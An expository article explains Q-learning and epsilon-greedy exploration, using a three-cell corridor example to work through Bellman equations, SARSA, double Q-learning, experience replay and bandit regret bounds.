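# Q-learning and epsilon-greedy exploration: how they work, when they converge, and what random exploration costs

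## Learning to act from reward alone

Q-learning is an algorithm by which a program learns, from trial and error, how good each available action is in each situation. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which nobody shows the program the right action. The program (the "agent") receives a number, the reward, after each action and must learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. It also needs a rule for choosing actions while it is still learning. The simplest in wide use is epsilon-greedy, under which the agent usually takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally takes a random one. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, count Q-learning among the most fundamental methods in the field. The deep Q-network,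 a version that stores its estimates in a neural network, reached human-level play on Atari video games.

Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of the problem in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The agent has to search by trial and error, and its rewards may arrive late. Watkins, in lecture slides also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates late rewards with a rat walking to a cup that holds its reward. He asks why the rat, having received nothing by the halfway point, doesn't learn that walking halfway earns nothing and stop setting out. An answer has to include a prediction, for each action, of all the reward that will follow from it, and Q-learning is a way of learning such predictions.

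### A corridor of three cells

In one example, an agent moves through a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the left. It starts in cell 1 and moves left or right at each step. A wall closes the left end, so moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. Moving right from cell 3 takes the agent off the end of the corridor and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

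The agent's current cell is the *state*, and moving left and moving right are the *actions*. One run from cell 1 to the exit is an *episode*, after which the agent starts again from cell 1. A *transition probability*, p(s′|s,a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the corridor these probabilities are all 0 or 1, so moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. On a slippery floor, the same move might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent in place.

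States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and reward may depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto, who set out the formalism in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on what counts as a state. If the exit opened only for an agent that had picked up a key in cell 1, the cell number would no longer be enough to define the state, and "cell 3 with the key" and "cell 3 without it" would have to be two different states.

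A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin in every cell". To compare the two, one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and this is the job of the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

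With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81. The discounted sum stays finite even if the task never ends. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. An exercise in the same chapter describes a maze robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement however long it trains, because every policy that eventually escapes earns exactly 1, no matter how many steps it takes.

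### Q* and the Bellman optimality equation

The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Q* is the action value when that policy is optimal. An agent that had Q* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. It would not need to know where the action leads, because Q* already includes the expected future rewards.

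Q* satisfies a consistency condition, the *Bellman optimality equation*:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward of the step, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The value after an episode ends is 0 because no more reward can follow. For a finite MDP, the equation has exactly one solution.

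With γ = 0.9, we can work out the corridor's action values backwards from the exit. Moving right from cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so its value is 1. Moving right from cell 2 gives no reward and leads to cell 3, where the best action is worth 1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left is worth 0.81 from cell 3 and 0.729 from cells 1 and 2. Moving right is best in every cell, but only by 0.081 in cell 1, because a wrong move there wastes just one step.

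The transition probabilities drop out of this calculation only because they are all 0 or 1. On the slippery floor, where each move fails with probability 0.2, the values of moving right from cells 1, 2 and 3 fall to about 0.75, 0.86 and 0.98. Computing these values requires knowing the failure probability.

### Dynamic programming, when the probabilities are available

Working backwards by hand succeeds because the corridor has an obvious end to start from. In general the Bellman equation is a system with one unknown per state-action pair, and the unknowns can depend on each other in circles. *Dynamic programming*, a family of methods that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s, solves the system by repetition. In the variant known as value iteration, one starts with any table of values, say all zeros. For every pair one computes the right-hand side of the equation from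 the current table and enters the result as the new value. Then one does it again, until the numbers stop changing. In the corridor four sweeps are enough:

| Action value | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
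| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

The reward's effect spreads back from the exit one cell per sweep, and the largest error in the table goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and then 0. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whatever the starting table, a fact Nanda and Chen use to motivate Q-learning. Cutting the largest error to a hundredth of its starting value therefore takes at most 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and at most 459 when γ = 0.99.

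In a large problem, even a single sweep can take too long. Sutton and Barto put the number of backgammon positions at about 10²⁰, and at a million positions a second, one sweep would take about three million years. One can instead update a single state at a time, in any order, and the table still converges to the right values as long as every state keeps being updated. The order could even be the one in which an agent visits the states.

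### Watkins's question

All of this requires knowing the transition probabilities and the expected rewards. For this reason, Barto, Sutton and Watkins do not call dynamic programming a learning method in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989).

In a short memoir headed *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that he was working on expert systems at the Philips research laboratories in 1987 when Sutton, whom he had just met at a workshop, gave him a paper about an algorithm that learned to balance a pole. Watkins wanted a theory of why the algorithm worked. In the company library he found a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, who assumed the whole MDP was known. He wondered whether a small animal living inside the MDP, ignorant of its structure and seeing one state at a time, could learn an optimal policy, and how much it would have to remember.

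Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from behavioural ecology, where biologists can use dynamic programming to work out what an animal ought to do. Watkins thought it implausible that animals perform such calculations. One alternative he proposed was Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of action values and after each step moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent doesn't have to sum over transition probabilities, because likely next states occur more often than unlikely ones and so carry more weight over many updates. It needs no model of its surroundings and has to remember only its last state and action, yet it can learn a policy that earns reward over a much longer period than it remembers.

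Without the model, however, an agent learns only about the actions it tries, and trying them takes time and sacrifices reward. Value iteration, by contrast, can update any entry of the table at will. In the corridor, an agent that starts with an empty table and flips a coin at each step needs 12 steps on average to reach the exit, against 3 for one that knows the way. An agent that stops exploring too early can lose more. Suppose the corridor has a second exit at the left end, with a reward of 0.1, and the agent finds that one first. If it then always takes the action that looks best, it will leave by the left exit forever, because its table still holds 0 for moving right from cell 1, where the true value is 0.81. Sutton and Barto call this the dilemma between exploration and exploitation, and regard it as unresolved after decades of study. Watkins remarks that reinforcement learning supplies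 only "half an algorithm", and that the control of exploration is the other half.

### Two ways to count the cost

Kakade's (2003) thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, examines how much experience an agent needs. *Sample complexity* is the number of interactions an agent needs to reach a stated accuracy ξ, but researchers define accuracy differently. Nanda and Chen count the steps until the expected error of the worst entry in the table is at most ξ. In the corridor, a ξ of 0.04 is good enough to act perfectly. The smallest difference between the values of left and right is 0.081, in cell 1, and two errors of 0.04 are too small to reverse which is higher.

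Kakade's own definition, as stated by Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, measures behaviour by counting the time steps on which the agent's current policy is worse than the optimal one by more than ξ. These steps can come at any time, and each adds one to the count, however much worse the policy is.

*Regret* is the total reward lost while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, express regret and the count of bad episodes through a single quantity. Let Δₖ be the gap, in episode k, between the expected reward of the optimal policy and that of the policy the agent is using. Then

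regret after T episodes = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

number of mistakes = the number of episodes with Δₖ > ξ

In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) give the corresponding pair of measures for tasks without episodes, where the gap is measured at every step. They note that a low value on one measure does not imply a low value on the other.

Two agents in the corridor show that regret and the number of mistakes can rank agents in opposite orders. If episodes last at most three steps and rewards are not discounted, the optimal policy earns 1 per episode. The first agent chooses its moves by coin flip for 80 episodes and always moves right after that. Coin flips reach the exit in time with probability 1/8, so the agent loses 7/8 of a reward on average in each of those episodes. Its regret is 70 and, at ξ = 0.1, it has made 80 mistakes. Neither number grows after that. The second agent always moves right with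 probability 0.983 in every cell. It loses about 0.05 per episode, which never counts as a mistake at ξ = 0.1, but after 10,000 episodes its regret is about 500 and still growing.

Which agent is preferable depends on the consequences of a bad episode. Dann and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to choose drug treatments. A few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects, but a doctor would certainly distinguish between them. Counting mistakes instead leaves out every loss below the threshold ξ, however often it recurs.

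A guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy can be turned into a guarantee on regret, but a weaker one than the best algorithms designed for low regret achieve. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes the obvious way, which is to spend the first episodes finding a policy within ξ of optimal and then use that policy for the rest of the run. If the search takes on the order of 1/ξ² episodes, the regret over T episodes is roughly 1/ξ² + ξT. This is smallest when ξ is about T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), compared with order √T for the best low-regret algorithms. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 with the first method and 1,000 with the second.

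Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee, for every problem, both a finite number of mistakes at small ξ and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even if the problems have only one state and two actions. If an agent permanently stops trying one action, there is some chance that it dropped the better one, and it then loses the same amount in every later episode. But it keeps making mistakes forever if it never stops trying the worse action.

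## The Q-learning update, step by step

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of its table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,·) is the *target*, a fresh estimate of what the action was worth. The whole bracket, the target minus the old entry, is the *temporal-difference error*. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that one update closes.

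The full algorithm also needs a way to choose actions. The version below uses epsilon-greedy, which chooses an action uniformly at random with probability ε, called the *exploration rate*.

```
set Q(s,a) = 0 for every state s and action a
for each episode:
    s ← starting state
    until the episode ends:
        with probability ε:  a ← any action, uniformly at random
        otherwise:           a ← the action with the highest Q(s,·)
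                             (break ties at random)
        take action a; observe the reward r and the next state s′
        if the episode has ended:  target ← r
        otherwise:                 target ← r + γ max Q(s′,·)
        Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [target − Q(s,a)]
        s ← s′
```

The starting values need not be zeros, although they affect which actions the agent tries first.

### What each part does

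The Bellman optimality equation averages over all possible next states, but the target uses only the one that occurred. On the slippery floor, moving right from cell 2 is worth about 0.857. If the whole table is correct, the target is 0.878 when the move succeeds and 0.771 when it fails. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.857, so the target is correct on average. The target also uses the table's entries in place of Q*, which researchers call bootstrapping. Early in learning those entries are wrong, so the target is wrong too.

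The learning rate α determines how much a single sample counts. With α = 1, every successful move would set the entry for cell 2 to 0.878 and every failure would cut it by a tenth, so the entry would never settle. With α = 0.1, it would hover around 0.857, usually within about 0.01. To settle there exactly, α has to shrink over time at a rate the convergence theorem specifies, but many practitioners use a constant. Kim and Laber (2026), in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA*, compared learning rates on two small benchmark tasks, Cliff Walking and Taxi. Performance fell sharply once α passed roughly 1.0 on Cliff Walking and 0.8 on Taxi, while very small rates left the agent far behind after the same number of iterations.

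When an action ends the episode, the target is r alone. This is easy to get wrong in code. If a program treated the agent's return to cell 1 as an ordinary step, the target for moving right from cell 3 would be 1 + 0.9 max Q(1,·), and the entry would climb towards 3.69 instead of 1. That would be the correct value if the corridor looped forever. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the target should still include the estimate of the next state's value, because more reward could have followed.

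Only Q(s,a) changes, because the step provided evidence about that pair alone. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) include a separate case in the rule under which every other entry keeps its old value. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so one update shifts many of them. In a table, a better estimate for cell 3 doesn't change the estimates for cell 2 until the agent next moves from cell 2 into cell 3.

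### Three episodes in the corridor

In this example, the agent always moves right along the three-cell corridor and never slips. All Q-values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Each row below shows one update to the Q-value for moving right from the given cell.

| Episode | Cell | Old entry | Target | Error | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
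| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.10125 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.225 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After three episodes the entries from left to right are 0.10125, 0.45 and 0.875. The true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

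Information about the reward moves back one cell per episode. The agent updates cell 1 before cell 2, and cell 2 before cell 3, so each update uses the next cell's entry as it stood at the end of the previous episode. In a corridor of 100 cells, the entry for cell 1 would stay at zero for 99 episodes even if the agent walked straight to the exit every time. Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, calls this "painfully slow".

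Each update only halves the error, which adds a further delay. After ten episodes the entries are about 0.766, 0.890 and 0.999. With α = 1 they would have been exactly right after three episodes, because nothing in this corridor is random.

The agent can choose the right actions well before its values are accurate. After the third episode, moving right already has the higher entry in every cell. This is partly luck, because the entries for moving left are still at their initial zeros, far below their true values, and will stay there until the agent tries moving left.

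### Off-policy learning, and SARSA

The *behaviour policy* chooses the agent's actions and so produces the data. An algorithm is *off-policy* if it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its target values s′ as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value there, even if it takes a different one.

SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan described in 1994, is the closest *on-policy* relative. Its name lists the five things that go into an update: state, action, reward, state, action. The agent first picks its next action a′ and then applies

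Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Starting from the table after three episodes, suppose the agent moves right from cell 2 and then makes an exploratory move left from cell 3. Under Q-learning, the target for moving right from cell 2 is 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, and the entry rises from 0.45 to about 0.619. Under SARSA, the target is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the entry drops to 0.225. The move right was equally good in both cases, but SARSA lowered its value because of the exploratory move that came next.

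Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) observe in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the two rules are the same if the agent never explores. With ε fixed above zero, they converge to different values. Q-learning converges to Q* if the learning rates are suitable and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. SARSA converges to the values of the best policy that takes a random action with probability ε. In the corridor with ε = 0.2, SARSA's entries for moving right tend to about 0.775, 0.880 and 1, a little below Q*, because they account for occasional steps in the wrong direction.

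Here the same actions have the highest values in both tables, but in other problems the best actions can differ. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which offers a penalized action. In the state before that one, the better choice for an agent that never explores is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. For an agent that takes exploratory actions half the time, the alternative is worth more, 58.8 to 58.6, because the agent is now likely to take the penalized action by accident. The cliff-walking task is the best-known example of such a difference.

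The choice between Q-learning and SARSA depends largely on whether exploration will ever stop. If a designer can switch it off after training, Q* is the better table to have. An agent that must explore forever will generally earn more reward by following SARSA's values, because acting greedily on Q* between forced random moves may not be the best policy available to it. Singh and colleagues admit that this second case is a bit odd in theory. Their proof needs α to shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent still explores but no longer learns from it. If ε also falls to zero, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often, SARSA converges to Q* as well.

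Off-policy learning also lets the agent learn from old logs or another agent's experience, provided that the data cover every state-action pair. Watkins and Dayan note that the steps in the data need not even be consecutive.

### Why the maximum overestimates

The maximum in the update also tends to overestimate the value of s′ when the action estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions in s′ are both worth exactly 0, and noise independently makes each estimate either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but their maximum is −1 only if both are −1, which has probability 1/4, and otherwise it is +1. The maximum therefore averages 0.5, although the true maximum is 0. With ten such actions, the average is about 0.998. This happens because the highest estimate tends to be one whose noise was positive.

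Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, put a lower bound on the effect for a simple case, in which a choice leads to a state with k actions whose rewards have normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. If the agent has tried each action N times, the first choice's value is too high on average by at least

γσ√(log k) / √(π N log 2)

With ten actions, σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and 100 tries of each action, the bound is about 0.09. Reducing it to 0.009 takes 10,000 tries of each action.

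Döring and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every entry would change no decision, so the harm comes from some actions gaining more than others. An agent can then prefer a poor option because it leads to a state with many noisy actions.

Bootstrapping can also magnify the error. When actions lead back to the same state, an entry that is too high raises its own next target. If taking the maximum adds an error of b at every update, the entries end up too high by γb/(1−γ), which is 19b for γ = 0.95.

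### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), traced the problem to using the same estimates twice, once to select the best action and again to value it. The remedy is to keep two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and to flip a coin after each step to decide which one to update. If the coin picks Q_A, the update is

a* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′,·)

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α[r + γQ_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a)]

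and otherwise the same with the tables exchanged. The tables learn from separate samples, so a lucky draw that makes an action look best in Q_A does nothing to raise its value in Q_B. In the example with two worthless actions, the average error falls from 0.5 to 0. The agent can still use both tables to choose what to do, for instance by being epsilon-greedy on their average.

The double rule can still be biased. Suppose one action is worth 0 and has no noise, while the other is worth −0.5 and its estimates are 0.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. The correct maximum is 0, but the ordinary maximum averages 0.25. Under the double rule, the worse action has the higher value in Q_A half the time, and its value in Q_B averages −0.5, so the estimate averages −0.25. Van Hasselt proves that the average error from this selection step is never positive, and that it is negative whenever an inferior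 action has some chance of being selected using Q_A. Both tables still converge to Q* under much the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

The first of van Hasselt's two experiments was a game of roulette with 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5.3 cents on average. The player could also walk away with $0. Every bet leads back to the same table, and γ was 0.95. Each trial updated all 171 entries. After 100,000 trials, ordinary Q-learning with α = 1/n, where n counts the updates to an entry, gave every bet a value between $22.63 and $22.67. With α = 1/n^0.8, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64. Double Q-learning got close to the true values far sooner and did not noticeably underestimate them.

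The two learning rates gave different results because they weight past targets differently. With α = 1/n, an entry is the plain average of all its past targets, so the inflated early ones count as much as recent ones, whereas α = 1/n^0.8 gives recent targets more weight. The estimated values of the bets were all too high by nearly the same amount, which would have been harmless if betting were the only option. But walking away ends the episode, so its target contains no maximum. Its entry therefore stayed at 0, and gambling looked far better.

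The second experiment used a small grid in which every step before the goal gave −12 or +10 at random, an average of −1, and the goal gave +5. The best route takes five actions and earns an average of 0.2 per step. Averaged over 10,000 runs, Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, evidently because it ranked the actions better. After 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly any closer than Q-learning's to the true value of about 0.36. If anything, the exploration method helped Q-learning, because epsilon-greedy picks overestimated actions more often and so gives their estimates more chances to be corrected.

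Later work suggests that double Q-learning is not better in general, and two small problems and a proof about the limit don't show that it is. Döring and colleagues construct a problem in which overestimation can mislead Q-learning and underestimation can mislead double Q-learning. They propose blending the two updates according to how variable each action's returns appear to be. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports experiments in which replacing overestimation with underestimation was undesirable, and its method controls the bias by taking the minimum over several estimates of each action's value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports that when the estimates contain approximation error, double Q-learning can have several approximate fixed points and may get stuck at a poor one.

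Another drawback is that each table receives only half the updates. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) finds that doubling the learning rate and averaging the two tables improves results further on a small problem designed to expose the bias.

### Moving reward back faster

In the corridor, the agent had seen the whole route to the reward by the end of the first episode, but one-step updates used only the last move. A *multi-step return* is a target that includes the rewards of several steps. Write G for the target at one step and G′ for the target at the next, with G′ = 0 after the episode ends. Then a common family of targets is

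G = r + γ[(1−λ) max Q(s′,·) + λG′]

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and λ = 1 gives the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent actually received. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first episode in the corridor would change all three entries at once, to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5.

Later rewards depend on later actions, including exploratory ones, so a bad exploratory action in cell 3 would lower the target for cell 1, as it does under SARSA. Watkins originally solved this by setting λ to 0 at any step where the next action is not the greedy one. This keeps the target off-policy, but when exploration is frequent, the target includes few of the later rewards. With four actions and ε = 0.4, three actions in ten are non-greedy.

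Peng and Williams (1996) kept λ constant and accepted the bias, an approach Daley describes as much faster in practice. Daley's method multiplies λ by a factor between 0 and 1 after an exploratory action, where 0 gives Watkins's rule and 1 gives Peng and Williams's. On a random walk of 19 states, intermediate factors gave faster initial learning than either extreme. With any factor above 0, however, the table no longer converges to Q* under a fixed exploring policy. According to *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the constant-λ method can still reach an optimal policy if the behaviour policy improves suitably during learning.

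*Experience replay* applies the same update more often. The agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) and later runs the update on it again. If it replays the corridor's first episode once, from the last step to the first, the entries become about 0.152, 0.338 and 0.75. Cell 1's entry is then higher after one real episode than it was after three without replay. The agent can reuse old steps because Q-learning is off-policy. The target uses only r and s′ from the stored transition, so it doesn't matter what the agent did next or which policy it was following.

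Watkins and Dayan remarked in 1992 that too much replay biases learning towards the particular sample the agent saw. In the limit, the agent finds the best actions for that sample and not for the real environment. If a slippery step failed twice in its only two tries, an agent that replays those tries a thousand times will learn that the step always fails.

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, analysed a version that replays M randomly chosen transitions after every K real steps. They proved that the table still converges to Q* if the agent keeps sampling every state-action pair often enough. Their bound suggests that replayed updates can replace real ones, which is useful when real steps are hard to collect. It doesn't show that replay reduces the total number of updates, which can grow a lot when M is large compared with K. They also proved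 that replay helps in a class of problems where the crucial transitions are so rare that ordinary Q-learning fails to find the optimal policy in the time available. In these problems, replaying the stored transitions afterwards recovers the optimal policy.

Even there, the agent must have experienced the rare transitions at least once. Replay would not correct the corridor's three entries for moving left, because the agent has never moved left.

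## The epsilon-greedy rule and its schedules

Under epsilon-greedy, the random draw that the agent makes with probability ε can also land on the greedy action. In a state with A actions, the probabilities are therefore

greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/A

each other action: ε/A

With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.925 and each of the other actions with probability 0.025. It departs from the greedy action on 7.5% of steps, not 10%, because the random choice can also land on the greedy action. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) credits Watkins with first presenting the epsilon-greedy rule.

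Breaking ties at random matters most at the start, when every entry is zero. In the corridor, the entries stay at zero until the agent first reaches the exit, so an agent that breaks ties at random moves left or right with equal probability and takes 12 steps on average to get there. Many library functions for finding a maximum return the first one in the list. If that is "left", an agent with ε = 0.1 moves right only 5% of the time and needs 8,040 steps on average to finish its first episode.

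### What the rule ignores

Suppose a state has four actions with estimates of 10, 9.9, 0 and −100. With ε = 0.1, each of the last three has a probability of 0.025. If the estimates are right, choosing the second action instead of the first lowers the expected return by 0.1 and choosing the fourth lowers it by 110, yet both are equally likely. The rule also ignores how many tries each estimate is based on. The 0 could be the average of a thousand tries or the result of a single unlucky one, and there would be much more reason to try the action again in the second case. The random draws at successive steps are independent, so the agent can't plan a series of exploratory actions to reach a part of the environment that it hasn't seen.

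*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) calls such random exploration *undirected*. *Directed* methods use what the agent has recorded, such as visit counts, to seek out what it knows little about.

Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, does take account of how bad an action looks. It chooses action a with probability

exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

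where the sum runs over all actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains, the choice becomes purely greedy as τ falls to zero and uniformly random as τ grows without limit. With τ = 1, the four estimates above give probabilities of about 0.525, 0.475, 0.00002 and practically zero. The agent often tries the close runner-up and almost never the disastrous action. But it now tries the third action about once in 42,000 visits, whether the estimate of 0 rests on one try or a thousand. Amin and colleagues accordingly class softmax as undirected too.

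The temperature also has to suit the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes softmax much greedier at the same τ. Singh and colleagues point out that epsilon-greedy uses only the ranking of the actions, so this change would not affect it.

### The cost in a one-state problem

The reward lost to random exploration is easiest to calculate in a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of A actions and receives a reward from a distribution that depends only on the action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news website that chooses a headline for each new visitor and counts clicks. Since actions don't affect later rounds, the agent needs only the average reward of each action. Q-learning computes this average with γ = 0 and α = 1/n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried.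 The *gap* of an action is the difference between the best action's mean reward and its own, and regret is the sum of the gaps of the actions chosen.

If two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, an agent with ε = 0.1 picks the worse one in at least 5% of rounds, even after it has learned which is better. This lowers its expected reward by at least 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) observe in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that any constant ε makes regret grow linearly with the number of rounds.

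Never exploring is worse. If the agent tries each action once and is greedy from then on, there is a 20% chance that the better action yields 0 on its one try while the worse yields 1. The better action's average then stays at zero while the worse action's stays above it, so the agent never goes back to the better one. This possibility alone reduces the reward per round by 0.02 on average, four times the long-run loss from exploring with ε = 0.1.

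A smaller ε wastes fewer rounds but takes longer to tell the actions apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, random draws cost at most εT in total. They also give each action about εT/A tries, enough to pin its mean down to within roughly √(A/(εT)), ignoring constants and logarithms. An action that wrongly looks best can't be much worse than the best by more than this amount, so mistaken greedy choices cost at most about T times as much, or √(AT/ε). Altogether,

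regret ≈ εT + √(AT/ε)

The two terms are equal when ε = (A/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order A^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the same rate. For two actions and a million rounds, ε should be about 0.013.

This choice requires knowing T in advance, but a falling ε avoids that. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* states that an ε of order t^(−1/3) in round t gives regret of order t^(2/3) at every t, up to a logarithmic factor. ε is 0.1 in round 1,000 and 0.01 in round 1,000,000, ignoring the factors that depend on A and log t.

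Methods that use uncertainty keep the lost reward to order √T. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), an agent that doesn't adapt its exploration to the rewards it observes can't do better than about T^(2/3). To see why, suppose a schedule sets aside n rounds for exploration. If the gap between two actions is close to 1, a few tries are enough to find the better one, and the agent loses reward of order n by exploring for the full n rounds. If the gap is about 1/√n, n tries are too few to detect it reliably, and the agent may lose about T/√n afterwards. A schedule fixed in advance has to allow for both cases.

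An adaptive agent can alternate between the two actions until their average rewards differ by clearly more than chance would explain, and then drop the worse one. If it still can't tell which is better after t rounds, the gap between their expected rewards is at most about 1/√t, so the agent has lost at most about √t in total expected reward.

### Letting ε fall as 1/t

Auer and colleagues proved that epsilon-greedy can achieve regret that grows only as the logarithm of T. Their schedule is

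ε = cA/(d²t), or 1 if this is larger

where d is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one, and c is a constant, for which any value above 5 is large enough. By round t, each action has had roughly (c/d²) log t random tries. The probability that these tries mislead the agent falls as a power of t, and c has to be large enough for it to fall faster than 1/t. Random draws and mistaken greedy choices together then cost at most order 1/t in round t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like log T.

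The bound is of order (A log T)/d², so it becomes useless as the gap shrinks. It therefore doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) limit, which holds for the least favourable gap.

The designer has to set d, based on the gap between the actions' expected rewards, before the agent has tried any action. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the right value is d = 0.1. With c = 6, the agent then draws at random in all of the first 1,200 rounds and in about 9,300 of the first million, which lowers its expected total reward by about 460. If the designer cautiously sets d = 0.01, the agent draws at random in about 374,000 of the first million rounds, and the expected loss rises to about 18,700. If d is too large, exploration can fade before the agent has found the better action.

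Auer and colleagues ran several algorithms on seven bandits with 2 or 10 actions, for 100,000 rounds each. Epsilon-greedy with the best c for each problem almost always performed best. But they set d to the true gap and searched for a good c separately on each bandit, which a designer facing a new problem can't do. No single c worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance dropped quickly as c moved away from its best value. Even the tuned version did relatively badly on two of the 10-action bandits, because it spread its exploration evenly over nine inferior actions. One of the other algorithms, which used estimates of uncertainty, did about as well in most cases without using the gap. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) also warns that the schedule's performance degrades quickly unless d is close to the smallest gap.

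Softmax has a similar problem with its temperature, τ. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, proved that if a schedule only lowers τ, the agent either keeps choosing worse actions for too long or risks settling on one of them. With two actions whose mean rewards differ by 0.1 and 1/τ = 2 log t, the agent still picks the worse action about 6% of the time after a million rounds, even if both estimates are exactly right. But if 1/τ grows faster than 2 log t from the start, regret is linear on some bandits. The better action may give no reward on its first few tries, and its probability then shrinks so fast that the agent may never try it again.

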